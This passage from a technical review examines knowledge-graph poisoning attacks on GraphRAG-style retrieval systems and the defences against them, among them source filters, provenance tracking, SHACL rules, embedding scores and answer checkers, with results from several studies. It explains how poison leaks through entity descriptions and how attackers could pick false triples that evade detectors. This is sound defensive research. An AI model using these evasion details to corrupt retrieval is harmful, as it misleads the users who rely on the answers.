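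Suppose a GraphRAG-type system builds a graph from the same five documents, and the model that writes the descriptions accepts the correction. The system retrieves five pieces of evidence and counts one vote for each.

| Retrieved piece | Documents behind it | Answer from this piece alone |
|---|---|---|
| Description of Manchester | 1 to 5 | England |
| Summary of its community | 1 to 5 | England |
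| Relation between Manchester and England | 5 | England |
| Relation between Manchester and Massachusetts | 1 to 4 | Massachusetts |
| Source text | 1 | Massachusetts |

England wins by three votes to two, although only document 5 supports it. A poisoned text in a passage store accounts for one vote, but document 5 accounts for all three because it influenced the description and the summary as well as its own relation.

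If the model had kept the accurate statement when it merged the documents, as Liang and colleagues say models tend to do, Massachusetts would have won by four to one. But the result would still have depended on one merging decision, repeated in two of the votes, rather than on five separate readings. An operator could make the votes independent again by dividing the documents into groups, building a separate graph from each, and voting among the graphs. That would multiply the computation needed for extraction and lose paths whose triples come from different groups.

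### Filtering by source

A source filter checks whether the operator approved a document, regardless of its wording. The best evidence for document-level filtering on a graph-based system comes from He's registered test of LightRAG on building regulations, which used a manifest listing approved files and their hashes. A chunk of text gained points if its file was on the list and the hash matched, and lost points if the system couldn't trace it to the list. Injected chunks therefore fell below the cutoff for being passed to the model.

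He ran this filter against the graph attack, with 72 poisoned questions and 78 others, each asked three times.

| Measure | No defence | Source filter |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success | 15.74% | 2.31% |
| Correct answers, poisoned questions | 42.13% | 85.65% |
| Correct answers, other questions | 89.74% | 92.31% |
| Refusal rate, poisoned questions | 0% | 0% |

The filter brought accuracy on the poisoned questions close to the system's normal level and did not rely on refusing to answer. In one defended run, the candidates for each poisoned question included about 55 injected chunks, but none of the 2,876 chunks that reached the model came from an injected document. An attacker can't get around the approved-list check by rewriting the text, because the wording doesn't affect whether a file is on the list.

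The hash should also expose edits to approved documents, like those Wen and colleagues made, unless the operator approves the altered version as a routine update.

Excluding unapproved text seems to work better than labelling it. When Liang and colleagues added credibility labels to the documents, GRAGPoison's success rate fell from 89.2% to 45.7%. The system still retrieved the labelled poison, and the model's answers still reflected it nearly half the time. The results for exclusion and labelling come from different systems and attacks, so they don't show how much better exclusion works.

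A separate test measured how the filter affects accuracy on a clean index. Accuracy did not change, and the lower end of the confidence interval was a loss of 4.64 percentage points, just inside the registered limit of 5. Another configuration lost 32 points. The source check can't explain that loss, because every document in the clean index was on the list and got the same source score. The two configurations differed in another part of the filter, a penalty for chunks that rank highly on one retrieval route but poorly or not at all on others. The second configuration compared different routes and evidently pushed out good text. An operator who copies He's design could therefore keep the source check and drop the penalty, though He did not test that version.

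### What still got through

A source filter can't distinguish a poisoned document from a genuine one that nobody has approved yet. One test of this used a real 2026 amendment to the fire safety guidance and 20 questions whose answers depended on it. The system answered 3 questions correctly when the amendment was not in the index and 16 when it was indexed and approved. When the amendment was indexed but unapproved, the system answered 17 correctly, even though the filter should have blocked the amendment.

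The filter had blocked only the amendment's chunks. For 16 of the questions, the amendment's wording was distinctive enough to search for in everything the model received. That wording appeared in the entity or relation descriptions for 14 of the 16, and never in the chunks. LightRAG had written the amendment's content into those descriptions during indexing, and the filter didn't inspect them.

This test used a genuine document, but poison can get through in the same way. With the source filter running, the graph attack still succeeded in 5 of 216 answers, and none of the five cited an injected passage. In two similar cases whose full context He recorded, the false claim appeared only in the descriptions.

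The leak did limited damage in this experiment, since attack success was still only 2.3%. But He's graph attack was a weakened version of GRAGPoison, and no attack in the thesis was written specifically to get through in the descriptions. An attack written to do that might succeed more often.

The leak also hid the filter's real effect on accuracy. If the filter had also blocked the descriptions, the score on the amendment questions would probably have been close to 3 out of 20. The finding that the filter did not reduce accuracy therefore doesn't apply to a filter that fully blocks unapproved documents.

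### Refusing a document before indexing

A filter that runs when a user asks a question is too late for a GraphRAG-type system, because the document's claims are already in the graph and its descriptions. Hiding the original text doesn't remove them. If the operator rejects the document before indexing, the extraction model never processes it.

He recommends that organisations treat adding documents as a privilege and admit new ones only through an authenticated, logged process enforced before indexing. For an existing graph, the equivalent is controlling who can write triples. The agents that Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues tested shared a login with write access, so a list of approved documents would not have stopped a direct edit.

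Admission control delays useful updates until someone approves them, and in a field like building regulation the newest document is often the one users need. Reviewing each source is practical for a few hundred official files but not for the open web or all of Wikipedia. The process also depends on trusting whoever approves documents, so an insider or a compromised official source could still poison the graph. Nor can it repair a graph that already contains poisoned data.

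### Recording the source of every fact

To trace and remove poison after indexing, the system has to record provenance for each triple and description as well as each chunk. He calls for this in the descriptions but did not build or test it.

Each triple would need a list of every document that supports it, with the version and the passage. Recording only one source isn't enough, because the system combines repeated relations into a single edge. If the operator later rejects a document, the triples it supports can stay only if another approved document also supports them.

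Descriptions are harder to correct after the system rejects a document, because a model merges and rewrites them. The system would have to keep the descriptions it extracted from each document. It could then delete those from the rejected document and write the merged description again from the rest. Attaching a list of source documents to the merged text would not be enough, since the list wouldn't show which sentence came from which document, and some sentences may be the model's own inferences from several sources.

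A blunter rule would hide any description that draws on an unapproved document, but this could remove a large part of the graph. If a share p of the documents is unapproved and a description draws on n documents chosen at random, the chance that at least one of them is unapproved is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With 1% of documents unapproved and 50 documents behind a description, that is about 39%. Community summaries and descriptions of well-connected entities draw on the most documents, so they would be hidden most often.

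Even complete records for everything the model receives would miss some influence. In work by Fei and colleagues (2026) on agents with graph memories, an untrusted change to the graph's structure altered which records the system selected. The selected records could all come from trusted sources. Because GraphRAG favours well-connected entities, false links could push a true fact out of the context without appearing there. To prevent this, the system would have to exclude unapproved links from the ranking as well as from the text it gives the model.

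## What it means to check a graph for consistency

A graph-level consistency check tests how well a fact fits other facts, the graph's schema or a trusted reference. It can catch a false triple that never passed through a document filter, such as one an attacker wrote straight into the graph. People use "consistency" for at least five different checks, which look for facts that break the schema, facts that contradict each other, facts that a statistical model rates as unlikely, odd changes in the graph's shape, and disagreement with outside evidence.

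### Three false triples about a painting

Imagine a small graph about art, with invented entities so that nobody can settle its facts from memory. It records the type of each entity (painting, artist, museum or city) and holds these triples, among others:

- (Winter Harbour, painted by, Clara Holm)
- (Winter Harbour, completed in, 1892)
- (Winter Harbour, held by, Fjord Museum)
- (Fjord Museum, located in, Bergen)
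- (Canal Museum, located in, Amsterdam)
- (Jonas Lind, died in, 1871)

An attacker adds three more:

- (Winter Harbour, painted by, Bergen), which makes a city the painter
- (Winter Harbour, held by, Canal Museum), which gives the painting a second location
- (Winter Harbour, painted by, Jonas Lind), which credits the painting to an artist who died 21 years before its completion

A careful attacker would avoid an error as clumsy as the city. Because of the second museum, a visitor could go to Amsterdam instead of Bergen. The Lind triple looks like any other attribution.

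### Schema rules

A schema rule compares a triple with what the schema allows. W3C, which sets web standards, recommends writing such rules in a language called SHACL. In SHACL, a "shape" sets conditions for a group of nodes, and a validator tests each node and reports any violations (W3C, *SHACL 1.2 Core*, working draft, 2026). In the draft's example, a person may have at most one social security number and may work only for things that the graph lists as companies.

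The art graph needs two similar rules. The value of "painted by" must be an artist, and a painting may have at most one value for "held by". The first rule catches Bergen. The second flags the two museums as a conflict but doesn't show which location is false. Lind passes both rules because he is an artist and the schema has to allow several painters, since artists sometimes work together.

Many relations allow several values. Ferranti, De Souza and colleagues (2024), in *Formalizing and validating Wikidata's property constraints using SHACL and SPARQL*, give the example of footballer Lionel Messi, whom Wikidata lists as a citizen of both Spain and Argentina. A rule allowing only one citizenship would flag a true fact, but without that rule an attacker can add a third country. An attacker can add a language to Chile's in the same way, in the example from Zhao and colleagues.

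Checking a single triple against these rules takes little compute. Most of the effort goes into writing the rules and recording the type of every entity. Published schemas are also often wrong about their own data, as *What Does an Ontology Catch?* (Orzechowski, Tawfiq and Kosciolek, 2026) found. The paper tested ontologies, which are formal schemas, as checks on the database queries that AI agents write. That task differs from checking stored triples but uses the same rules about types.

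On UniProt, a protein database, checks against the official ontology wrongly flagged 15.0% of 3,630 correct queries. The rate was 9.7% with a schema that the researchers derived from the data, and 1.2% to 1.3% with schemas that a language model wrote from a summary of the data. (The summary's identifiers were disguised, and the model's results were less stable when they weren't.) Many false alarms came from terms that the data uses but the official ontology doesn't declare. Some of the data also contradicts the ontology. For example, the ontology allows only one value for each of five properties, but some entries have two.

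The missed errors matter more for poisoning. When the researchers replaced an item in a correct query with another of the same type, the official ontology caught 3.1% of the errors, the data-derived schema caught 5.8%, and the disguised-summary schemas caught none. Randomly flagging the same share of queries as the official ontology flagged overall would have caught 47.9%. Replacing Fjord Museum with Canal Museum is this kind of error, as are most of the false triples that Zhao and colleagues built from existing entities and relations.

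A violation doesn't prove that the data is wrong. *Wikidata on MARS* (2020) treats constraint violations in Wikidata as signals that something is questionable. *Formalizing Repairs for Wikidata Constraint Violations* includes changes to the constraint or the class hierarchy among the possible repairs.

### Rules that join several triples

The Lind attribution becomes impossible only when someone combines it with two other triples. A rule for this would be:

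painted by(w, a) ∧ completed in(w, y) ∧ died in(a, d) ∧ y > d → violation

Here w is the work, a the artist, y the year the work was completed and d the year the artist died. For Winter Harbour and Lind, 1892 is greater than 1871, so the rule reports a violation. No single triple is enough to show the problem. One records that Lind was a painter, another that the painting dates from 1892, and a third that Lind died in 1871.

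As with the two museums, the rule finds a conflict without showing which fact is false. A mistake in Lind's date of death would produce the same violation. The rule also has exceptions, since a pupil may finish a painting after the teacher has died.

Rules like this are harder to evade in combination. An attacker who knows the date rule could add a triple that gives Lind's year of death as 1899. But a single-value rule, which allows each person only one date of death, would flag the conflict with the true date. To avoid both rules, the attacker would need permission to delete the true date or would have to pick an artist with no date of death in the graph. Orzechowski and colleagues' checker returns "unknown" when it lacks the evidence to decide, and doesn't flag those cases.

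SHACL's core language can express some rules that join triples. For others, W3C's *SHACL 1.2 SPARQL Extensions* (2025) lets the rule contain a SPARQL query. Ferranti and colleagues found that the core language could not express 2 of Wikidata's 32 types of property constraint and handled another 4 badly or only in part. They wrote SPARQL queries for all 32 types.

The larger drawback is that an expert has to anticipate each contradiction. Some methods avoid this by learning rules from the graph. *A Survey of Task-Oriented Knowledge Graph Reasoning* (2025) describes one that learns "soft" rules from common patterns and flags the triples that don't fit. These rules only capture what is usual, so the method will also flag unusual facts that are true.

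### Plausibility scores from embeddings

The embedding models used for link prediction can also score triples that are already in the graph. In TransE, an early model that many detectors still build on, the score is

‖h + r − t‖

where h, r and t are the vectors of the head, relation and tail. Adding r to h gives a point where the tail ought to be, and the score is the distance from that point to the actual tail. A small distance means a plausible triple.

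Suppose Winter Harbour has the vector (1, 1) and "painted by" has (2, 1). Their sum is (3, 2), and the three candidate painters score as follows.

| Candidate painter | Vector | Distance from (3, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Clara Holm | (3.1, 2.0) | 0.10 |
| Jonas Lind | (3.2, 2.2) | 0.28 |
| Bergen | (−1, 5) | 5.00 |

These numbers are invented, and real models use many more dimensions, but the pattern is typical. Training tends to put entities with similar relations close together. Lind and Holm both painted harbours and hang in the same museums, so Lind ends up near where the painter should be. Any cutoff between 0.28 and 5 would flag Bergen and pass Lind. The formula doesn't compare dates, so the score is no worse even though 1892 comes after 1871. Canal Museum would probably pass too, since museums resemble each other.

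The method needs no handwritten rules, but it needs many triples about each entity and a training run over the whole graph. The operator also has to choose the cutoff for calling a triple false, because even a model that ranks well doesn't supply one. *TRIAGE* (2026) points out that link prediction ranks alternatives, while checking a given triple is a yes-or-no decision.

Poison can also distort the detector, because a detector trained on a poisoned graph is trained to score the false triples well. An attacker who can query the scores could also choose false triples that already score well. Memariani and colleagues suggest, as future work, an attack that deletes a true triple and inserts a false one chosen for its high plausibility. They also warn that a highly plausible triple may have little influence when many others support it.

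### Unusual structure

Structural checks look for odd shapes or sudden changes in the graph, regardless of what the facts mean. They should most easily find attacks that work by making a false entity well connected. GRAGPoison, for example, links each of five supporting entities to both ends of the false relation. Including the false relation itself, that makes 11 links among 7 nodes, out of 21 possible pairs. This density of 52% would stand out in most graphs, where very few pairs of nodes are linked.

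A check on growth could compare a node's new links with the usual rate. If artists in the graph gain an average of 0.5 links a week, with a standard deviation of 1, an artist who gains 10 in a week is 9.5 standard deviations above the mean. The counting takes little compute, but the operator needs a record of when each link arrived and enough history to know what is normal.

None of the three false triples in the art graph would trigger such a check, because each adds only one link. An attacker who needs many links could spread them over several weeks. Honest editors also cause bursts. If Fjord Museum put its whole catalogue online, hundreds of links might appear in a day.

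### Trusted references and independent paths

Fjord Museum's own catalogue, if it covers the painting, would expose all three false triples. It would also show which museum and painter are correct, which no check inside the graph can do reliably. Liu, Liu and Hu (2023), in *Knowledge Graph Error Detection with Contrastive Confidence Adaption*, describe two earlier systems that check a graph against outside sources. DeFacto looks for support on web pages, and CrossVal compares the graph with a human-curated one. Web pages are a weak reference against poisoning because the attacker may be able to write one.

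In *OntoKG-EQ*, Nasir, Saeed and colleagues (2026) show that checking a graph against a reference can catch errors that a schema misses. Their graphs of three stock markets all satisfied the SHACL rules, but audits against the sources exposed scaling errors. For a graph of hospital waiting times in England, they recalculated the figures from the publisher's workbook and matched all 532 providers. A check like this needs a source that covers the same facts and a way to match its names to the graph's entities. Few graphs have a source that covers everything in them, and an operator who had one could answer many questions directly from it.

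Other paths in the graph can serve as weaker evidence. Suppose an exhibition showed Winter Harbour and Holm took part in it. These two triples form a second route between the painting and Holm, which makes the attribution to her more likely without proving it. The second route adds nothing if its triples came from the same document as the attribution, so the system needs provenance for every triple on that route.

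The table shows how each check would handle the three false triples.

| Check | Bergen as painter | Second museum | Lind as painter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schema rules | Catches | Finds the conflict | Misses |
| Rule on painters' dates | Misses | Misses | Finds the conflict |
| Embedding plausibility | Probably catches | Probably misses | Probably misses |
| Structural anomalies | Misses | Misses | Misses |
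| Museum's catalogue | Catches | Catches and gives the right museum | Catches and gives the right painter |

### How well detectors find plausible errors

Research on error detection mostly concerns accidental mistakes, and its benchmarks have usually been easy. The standard method replaces one entity in a true triple at random, which tends to produce errors like the Bergen example. Real mistakes are often more like the Lind example, such as a triple Liu and colleagues cite from FB15K-237 that gives a comedian's profession as "disc jockey".

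They tested nine detectors on FB15K-237 and WN18RR, with three types of false triple:

- Random errors replace one part of a true triple with anything.
- Similar errors replace the tail with another entity that already appears with the same relation, favouring entities with similar descriptions.
- "Adversarial" errors are wrong answers that TransE itself ranks in its top ten.

In each test, false triples made up 5% of the graph. The detector ranked every triple from most to least suspicious, and its score was the share of the top 5% that was false. A detector that ranked them at random would score about 5%.

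| Detector | FB15K-237: random | Similar | Adversarial | WN18RR: random | Similar | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransE | 72.6% | 30.4% | 12.5% | 43.4% | 35.1% | 31.4% |
| KGTtm | 73.0% | 31.8% | 12.8% | 44.8% | 39.1% | 35.9% |
| CAGED | 75.8% | 33.1% | 12.6% | 48.6% | 38.8% | 37.3% |
| KG-BERT | 67.4% | 33.6% | 19.9% | 80.6% | 63.3% | 59.9% |
| CCA | 76.8% | 45.3% | 24.0% | 80.7% | 65.7% | 54.5% |

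KGTtm adds evidence from paths to TransE's score. CAGED trains an embedding model that also compares different views of each triple. Both do well on random errors in FB15K-237 but only slightly better than TransE on the other errors. The small improvement on adversarial errors is unsurprising, because both detectors use TransE's score and the researchers selected those errors for scoring well on it. An attacker who knows the detector could select false triples in the same way.

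KG-BERT reads descriptions of the entities and relations, and CCA, the researchers' own detector, combines such descriptions with the graph's structure. The descriptions help most on WN18RR, where the average entity has about 5 links, compared with 45 in FB15K-237. The descriptions in these tests were clean, but in a GraphRAG-type system, poisoning may already have altered them.

Even in a dense graph, an error can be hard to detect if the entities involved have few links. One false triple in FB15K-237 involved two entities with 15 and 17 links. CAGED ranked it in the top 35.1% of suspicious triples, far too low for anyone to review it, while CCA ranked it in the top 2.2%.

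Other studies have used different errors, but they don't fill the gap. *Draw a Portrait of Your Graph Data* (2025) trained a neural network on a graph derived from Freebase and sorted triples by how difficult they were for the network. The hard group contained 15.1% of the test triples and 48.9% of the false ones, so slightly more than half of the false triples were outside it. *Type Information-Assisted Self-Supervised Knowledge Graph Denoising* (2025) looked instead for errors already in its datasets, on the grounds that people usually don't know what real errors in a graph look like.

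None of these three studies tested poison designed to change an answer. The adversarial errors come closest because they look plausible to a model, but they weren't chosen to complete a path or to evade CCA. CCA's 24% on FB15K-237 is therefore probably a better guide to its performance against a careful attacker than its 77% on random errors, though an attacker who targets CCA directly might push the figure lower.

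### Why most alarms are false

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when poison is rare. Suppose that a graph has 20,000 relations and 50 of them are poisoned. A detector that catches 90% of poison and wrongly flags 2% of sound relations would flag 45 poisoned relations and 399 sound ones, since 2% of 19,950 is 399. Only 45 of the 444 flags, or about one in ten, would be right. In general,

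share of flags that are right = pc / (pc + (1 − p)f)

where p is the share of relations that are poisoned, c the share of poison that the detector catches and f its false-alarm rate. The same detector looks much better on a graph with more errors.

| Share of relations that are false | False relations flagged | Sound relations flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% (the example) | 45 | 399 | 10% |
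| 5% (as in the tests by Liu and colleagues) | 900 | 380 | 70% |
| 26% (as in NELL) | 4,680 | 296 | 94% |

*A Survey of Task-Oriented Knowledge Graph Reasoning* puts the error rate of NELL, a graph built automatically from text, at about 26%. A detector that performs well on a graph like that could be nearly useless for finding a few poisoned relations in an otherwise clean one. For half of the flags in the example to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 2% to about 0.23%.

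A poisoned triple that breaks a consistency rule can be hard to notice in a graph that already contains many ordinary violations. *A Study of the Quality of Wikidata* (2021) found that up to 20% of statements broke the type rules that Wikidata's editors had marked as suggestions. For the normal type rules, which are the majority, the rate was below 1%. Fixing both kinds of violation would have taken about 4.7 million edits.

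If the operator deleted everything the detector flagged, the example graph would lose 399 sound relations, some of them on paths to correct answers. Attackers could also exploit automatic deletion, for example by adding Canal Museum as a second location so that the system deletes the true one. Having a person review each flag is safer, but at two minutes per flag, 444 flags would take almost 15 hours. Reviewers may also stop paying attention, since about 90% of the flags in this example are false. Orzechowski and colleagues cite Google's requirement that automatic checks in its code review keep effective false positives below 10%.

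Adding detectors doesn't necessarily help. When Orzechowski and colleagues combined the official UniProt ontology with the data-derived schema, the false-alarm rate rose to 23.6%, higher than for either one alone. Requiring two detectors to agree reduces false alarms. If two detectors like the one in the example made independent mistakes, they would both flag about 40 poisoned relations and only 8 sound ones. But two detectors based on TransE would tend to flag the same sound relations and miss many of the same poisoned ones. A rule on dates and a check against a catalogue are more likely to make independent mistakes.

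### When to run the checks

Checking a fact when it is written to the graph can stop poison before anyone retrieves it. Schema rules and the date rule suit this stage because they need only the new triple and a few of its neighbours. *Automatically Building and Updating a Knowledge Graph of MLIP Models* (2026) describes a build process in which SHACL lists the violations, a language model corrects them, and the two steps repeat until no new problems appear. In one case, the check flagged an entry on a model's pretraining that didn't name the dataset, but a false dataset name of the right type would have satisfied such a rule.

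Language models can also judge new triples directly. In *Less is More* (2025), a model scores the reliability of each extracted triple on its own, and the system drops those below a threshold. This could remove Bergen, but the model scores each triple without the two dates that rule out Lind. *Knowledge Graph-Driven Expert-Level Reasoning for Neuroscience* (2026) keeps a triple only if two different models both accept it as accurate in the context of the source textbook. This check rejected 1,843 triples and kept 6,157. It protects against extraction errors, but if the textbook were poisoned, a false claim copied accurately from it could pass.

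The order of edits also matters. Suppose the attacker credits the painting to Lind before the graph contains his date of death. The date rule can't be checked without that date, so the triple is accepted. When an honest editor later adds 1871 as the year of his death, the graph violates the rule, and a system that resolves violations by removing the latest edit would remove the true date.

A periodic audit of the whole graph can find contradictions that appeared only after later edits. Embedding models need such an audit because they train on the whole graph, and checks for unusual clusters need one too. Larger graphs take more work to audit. When Ferranti and colleagues ran their queries on Wikidata, which then had more than 14 billion triples, the public query service timed out on some of the most violated constraints. Poisoned data also stays active until the next audit, so monthly audits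 could allow a month of wrong answers.

Auditing only the merged graph can hide problems in individual sources. Nasir and colleagues cite a study of railway data in which one contributor's graph lacked a reference, but the merged graph passed the check because another contributor had supplied it. An operator who records which source each triple came from can also audit each source separately.

When a question retrieves a subgraph, the system checks far fewer facts, and poison may make up a much larger share of them. Suppose a targeted question retrieves 20 relations, 5 of them poisoned. The detector from the example would flag an average of 4.5 poisoned relations and 0.3 sound ones, so about 94% of its flags would be right. On a question that nobody has attacked, every flag is false. With 20 sound relations and a false-alarm rate of 2%, the chance of at least one false flag is 1 − 0.98²⁰,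 or about 33%. A system that refused to answer whenever any relation was flagged would therefore refuse about a third of ordinary questions.

The retrieved subgraph may also lack the evidence needed to apply a rule. If a user asks who painted Winter Harbour, a retriever would probably return the two attributions but not Lind's date of death, since the date isn't part of the question. To apply the date rule, the system would have to fetch the dates for each candidate painter, which would slow every answer.

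In a GraphRAG-type system, a false claim may reach the model through an entity description without appearing in any retrieved triple, as happened in He's tests of LightRAG. Rules that check triples would miss the claim unless the system first extracted it from the description, which would require another model call and could introduce errors.

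## How graph-level defences have performed in tests

Researchers have proposed many more graph-level defences than they have tested against deliberate poisoning. A graph check made no measurable difference in He's test, which is again the most complete because it ran the check alone and in every combination with two other defences, and also counted refusals.

### Checking the graph against trusted values

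He's check compares the graph with a trusted reference, a table of 145 rows extracted from the official building regulations. Each row has a subject, a relation, a comparison, a value and a unit. For example, a row could record that an escape stair must be at least 800 mm wide. For each question, the system looks for numbers in the relations it retrieves and matches them with rows that have the same subject, type of relation and unit. It removes any relation whose number breaks the comparison, such as one that gives the stair's minimum width as 700 mm.

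The test used the same graph attack and the same questions (72 poisoned and 78 others) as the source filter test. The attack succeeded in 34 of 216 answers (15.7%) without the check and 36 (16.7%) with it. With the check, accuracy rose from 42.1% to 44.9% on the poisoned questions and fell from 89.7% to 87.2% on the others. These differences are too small to mean much, since the undefended system's accuracy on the poisoned questions varied from 38.9% to 47.2% across three runs.

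One reason for the failure is that the table covered too few of the benchmark's answers. Many are lists, rules or explanations that don't fit a row with a number and a unit. The check could be applied to this attack on only 67 of the 150 questions. If those were spread evenly across poisoned and clean questions, they included about 32 of the 72 poisoned ones, so even a perfect check would have missed more than half of the attacks.

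The graph attack also fell outside what the check tested, because it used false claims about when a provision applies and left the provision's number unchanged. For example, a relation stating that the stair rule doesn't cover a certain type of building contains no width to compare with 800 mm.

Most importantly, the check removed only relations, so the poisoned passages still reached the model, and its answers cited 98.1% of them. Removing a false relation does little if the model still receives the same claim in the accompanying text.

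The comparison rule has another weakness, at least as the thesis describes it. A false width of 900 mm satisfies "at least 800 mm", so the check would keep a relation that overstates the required width. That error is less dangerous than one that allows a stair to be too narrow, but the answer would still be wrong.

The result is good evidence that a narrow check can fail against poison that changes a different kind of fact, but much weaker evidence against graph checks in general. A broader check could record which buildings a provision covers and examine passages and descriptions as well as relations. The thesis did not test such a check, nor did it test schema rules, embedding scores or structural checks. Even for the narrow check, an improvement would have been statistically significant only if it covered at least five of the 72 questions, or about 7 percentage points. The experiment could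 have missed a smaller benefit, although the observed change was in the wrong direction.

Even when the source filter blocked the poisoned passages, adding the graph check only lowered successful attacks from five to four. The remaining poison probably came through the entity and relation descriptions, which, like the passages, the graph check doesn't inspect.

### Refusals that look like detection

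The third defence in the thesis checks the answer after the model has written it. A smaller model compares each sentence with the sources it cites and classifies them as supporting it, contradicting it or doing neither. If any sentence lacks support or a source contradicts it, the system withholds the answer and advises the user to check the original regulations.

Before the attacks, he had decided that a defence would pass if it cut the attack success rate to half the undefended rate or to 10%, whichever was lower. Here, the threshold was 7.9%. The table gives the results for all eight combinations, with refusals counted as wrong answers.

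| Defences in use | Attack success | Refused, poisoned questions | Correct, poisoned questions | Correct, other questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.7% | 0% | 42.1% | 89.7% |
| Graph check | 16.7% | 0% | 44.9% | 87.2% |
| Answer check | 4.6% | 72.2% | 4.6% | 15.4% |
| Graph and answer checks | 4.6% | 68.5% | 6.9% | 17.9% |
| Source filter | 2.3% | 0% | 85.6% | 92.3% |
| Source filter and graph check | 1.9% | 0.9% | 84.3% | 91.0% |
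| Source filter and answer check | 0% | 76.9% | 19.4% | 32.1% |
| All three | 0% | 79.6% | 16.7% | about 26% |

(The last figure is calculated from single answers. The others in that column use the majority of three runs.)

Every combination passed except the graph check alone, but the four that included the answer check refused 69% to 80% of the poisoned questions. The usual definition of attack success counts a refusal as a failed attack, so a system that refused every question would have an attack success rate of zero.

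When the answer check was used on its own, refusals accounted for the whole fall in attack success. The check let through 60 of the 216 answers, of which 10 were correct and 10 gave the attacker's value. The attack therefore succeeded in 16.7% of the answers users received, slightly more than the 15.7% without any defence.

With all three defences on, the system withheld answers to 80% of poisoned questions and 73% of the others, so a refusal was very weak evidence of an attack. The checker never reported a contradiction, and every refusal in the main run followed a verdict that the sources neither supported nor contradicted the sentence being checked.

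This was partly because LightRAG cites whole files. The checker had to compare each sentence with many unrelated passages, and it rejected almost everything that the sources did not support literally. A checker with exact citations might refuse far less often, but the thesis did not test one.

Even with exact citations, a poisoned passage would still support the false answer. Without the source filter, the checker tended to be more confident about wrong answers than right ones. In a random pair of one correct and one incorrect answer, the correct one would have the higher confidence only 21% of the time. With the filter, this rose to 58%, still not much better than chance.

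Adding the answer check to the source filter cut the attack success rate from 2.3% to zero, preventing five successful attacks, but it also lost 143 correct answers to poisoned questions. The source filter raised accuracy on poisoned questions by 43.5 points on its own, but by only 14.8 points when the answer check was already on.

### What Liang and colleagues tried against GRAGPoison

Liang and colleagues tested GRAGPoison against five defences that work on the question, the prompt, the answer or the source text. None of them checks the graph itself, so GRAGPoison's success against them isn't evidence that graph checks fail.

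The researchers tested paraphrasing as a defence by having GPT-4o write five versions of each question and averaging the attack's success over them. In a second defence, they let the model use its own knowledge by removing GraphRAG's standard instruction to leave out information that the retrieved material doesn't support.

| Question set | Attack success, no defence | Change with paraphrasing | Change with the model's own knowledge |
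|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 91.1% | −1.5 points | −2.1 points |
| Geographic | 81.1% | 0.0 | −2.2 points |
| Medical | 83.5% | −2.9 points | −5.8 points |
| Cybersecurity | 98.2% | 0.0 | −0.9 points |

The rates without a defence match those from the tests in which the attacker knew which part of the graph each question used, so the attacker here was stronger than in the main experiment.

Paraphrasing the question did little as a defence because the new wording still names the same entities, so GraphRAG retrieves the same part of the graph. For example, "How can someone stop Stuxnet?" leads to the same false relation as "How to mitigate the malware Stuxnet?"

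The test of the model's own knowledge was weak because the researchers allowed the model to use that knowledge but did not tell it to check the retrieved facts. Explicit checking works better in some settings, as TrustRAG's second stage did against PoisonedRAG. But nobody has shown that it would work as well against GRAGPoison, whose false dates could lead the model to discount its own knowledge.

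The third defence had the system answer each question three times with some randomness, then used another model to check whether the reasoning behind the answers was consistent. This prevented roughly 10% of attacks on the geographic and medical questions and was ineffective on the cybersecurity ones. The method relies on poisoning causing the model to use true evidence in some answers and false evidence in others. If the model uses the false relation every time, all three answers will agree. The method also requires three answers and a comparison for every question, and the added randomness makes the answers less stable.

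A perplexity filter did no better. It separated poison written by GPT-4o from clean text about as well as chance (an AUC of 0.53, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). It did somewhat better on poison from the smaller Llama model, but catching 80% of it meant wrongly flagging 60% of clean text.

Source labels were the only one of the five defences with a large effect. The researchers added a sentence to every text rating its trustworthiness, with 3 out of 5 for questionable sources and 5 out of 5 for clean ones. The fall in attack success from 89.2% to 45.7% was only on MuSiQue, and the paper gives no figure for accuracy on clean questions. The researchers also knew which texts they had poisoned, so every label was correct. An operator would have to rate sources without knowing this, and would probably rate some poisoned texts too high and some honest sources too low.

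Liang and colleagues also describe a fuller version, in which each entity, relation and summary carries the trust level of its sources and the retriever uses these levels to rank evidence. This would be closer to a graph-level defence, but they did not build it because it would mean re-engineering GraphRAG.

### Defences that compare claims

Several newer defences look at claims and how they conflict. He's literature review describes the designs of four of them without giving their results.

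HoG-GRAG (Alizadeh Noughabi, Zarrinkalam and Dehghantanha, 2026) comes closest to checking reasoning paths. It splits a question that needs several facts into an ordered series of smaller questions. At each step, or hop, it looks for inconsistencies that poison may have caused and removes the entities and relations involved.

For the film question, the steps might be where the crew filmed, which state or country that place is in, and which country that state belongs to. The second step would return both Massachusetts and England for Manchester, a useful warning of a conflict. Like a schema rule, this check can find a conflict without showing which fact is false. It should also work less well when a relation allows several values, such as the languages of Chile.

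Wu and colleagues (2026) address poisoned agent memories by comparing what is in memory with a second graph that the agent doesn't use for retrieval. The level of protection depends on the source of the second graph's facts. If the system builds both from the same conversations, an attacker's message could put the same false relation in each. If the second graph comes from approved records, it works more like the museum catalogue in the painting example and also has limited coverage.

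A 2026 preprint on write-time conflict governance proposes resolving conflicts before they enter the graph, using the time and confidence of each relation. This could stop poison before any user sees it. But GRAGPoison and KEPo both present their false claims as the latest information, so a rule that prefers newer relations would help these attacks unless the confidence score counted strongly against the false claims. A score based on the text's wording would be poor protection, because an attacker can write text that sounds confident.

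LedgerRAG (Wang and colleagues, 2026) keeps a ledger of the evidence behind each claim in an answer, including when the claim is valid, how authoritative its source is and which other claims it conflicts with. The system uses these records to decide whether to search again, refresh its evidence or stop. It was designed mainly to handle knowledge that changes over time. In a poisoning attack, the ledger could show that a false claim rests on one weak source, provided the system records sources accurately and the attacker can't write to a trusted one.

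He points out that all four weigh sources against one another and none checks the graph's values against an authoritative table. The thesis's own table had authoritative values but covered only part of what an attacker could change.

The attack on agent memories in *ShadowMerge* depends on the type of conflict that these defences check for, but Luo and colleagues tested only one defence, rewording messages before storage. Rewording left average attack success unchanged. Success fell from 90% to 80% on the shopping questions and rose from 92% to 100% on the tasks with tools, but each set had only 50 questions, so a 10-point change is five questions.

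The researchers suggest that a memory system should check whether a new relation conflicts with an existing value, whether the user has the authority to change that value, and whether other users should see the conflict before someone resolves it. The second check may be the most useful in a shared memory, because the system can do it without knowing which value is true. The researchers propose these checks as future work and note that someone would have to measure the delays and false alarms.

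### Training the model to resist a corrupted graph

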